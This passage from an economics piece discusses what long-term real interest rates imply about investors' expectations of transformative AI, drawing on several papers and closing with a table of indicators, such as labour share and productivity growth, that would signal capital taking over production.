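*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses the standard theory of saving to infer investors' expectations from bond prices. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, so the real interest rate rises by η percentage points for each extra percentage point of expected consumption growth, where η is again people's dislike of changes in consumption. A risk that AI will kill everyone would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. Chow and colleagues pointed out in an earlier essay that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either investors thought transformative AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong.

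The size of the effect depends on how confident investors are that growth will accelerate. If growth stayed at 2% until 2030 and then jumped to 17%, people would be 2.3 times as rich by 2036 as they would have been otherwise. With η at 1, certainty about that outcome would add about 8 percentage points to the yearly return on a ten-year bond bought at the end of 2026. Even odds would add about 3 points, and a 10% chance only 0.6. In Stanford's tracker, ten-year real rates are elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. This rules out investors being convinced of the early switch, but is consistent with their giving it a 10% chance.

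Interest rates are also an ambiguous sign. Most economists whose forecasts The Business Times collected expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates two or three times within four months because of inflation, and heavy borrowing for data centres would push rates up regardless of what the data centres later produced. Faster growth also might not raise rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth brought new goods that people badly wanted, such as treatments that added decades of life, money in 2040 might be worth as much to them as money now.

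*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a motive that the simple formula leaves out. If each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, households compete to be rich by then. In the model, this competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. Actual rates are far lower, so investors either don't expect AI to arrive soon or aren't competing in this way.

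### Readings that would signal a change

The thresholds below are judgements. They lie beyond the ordinary swings described above, or come from the worked examples.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Reading that would suggest capital is taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Labour content of the AI supply chain, by cost | Not measured. Capital's share in electronics is flat | Below 10%, and staying there while production multiplies |
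| Computers' share of income | Below 4.5% since 1985 | Above 4.5% and still rising years after most firms have adopted AI |
| Labour productivity growth | 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Above 4% for three years, with output speeding up and hours not falling |
| Labour share, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026 | Falling by two points a year for several years, with profit margins and depreciation steady |
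| Capital relative to yearly output | About 3 | Falling towards 1 during an investment boom |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Elevated, within its historical range | Three points or more above that range, without a tightening by the central bank |
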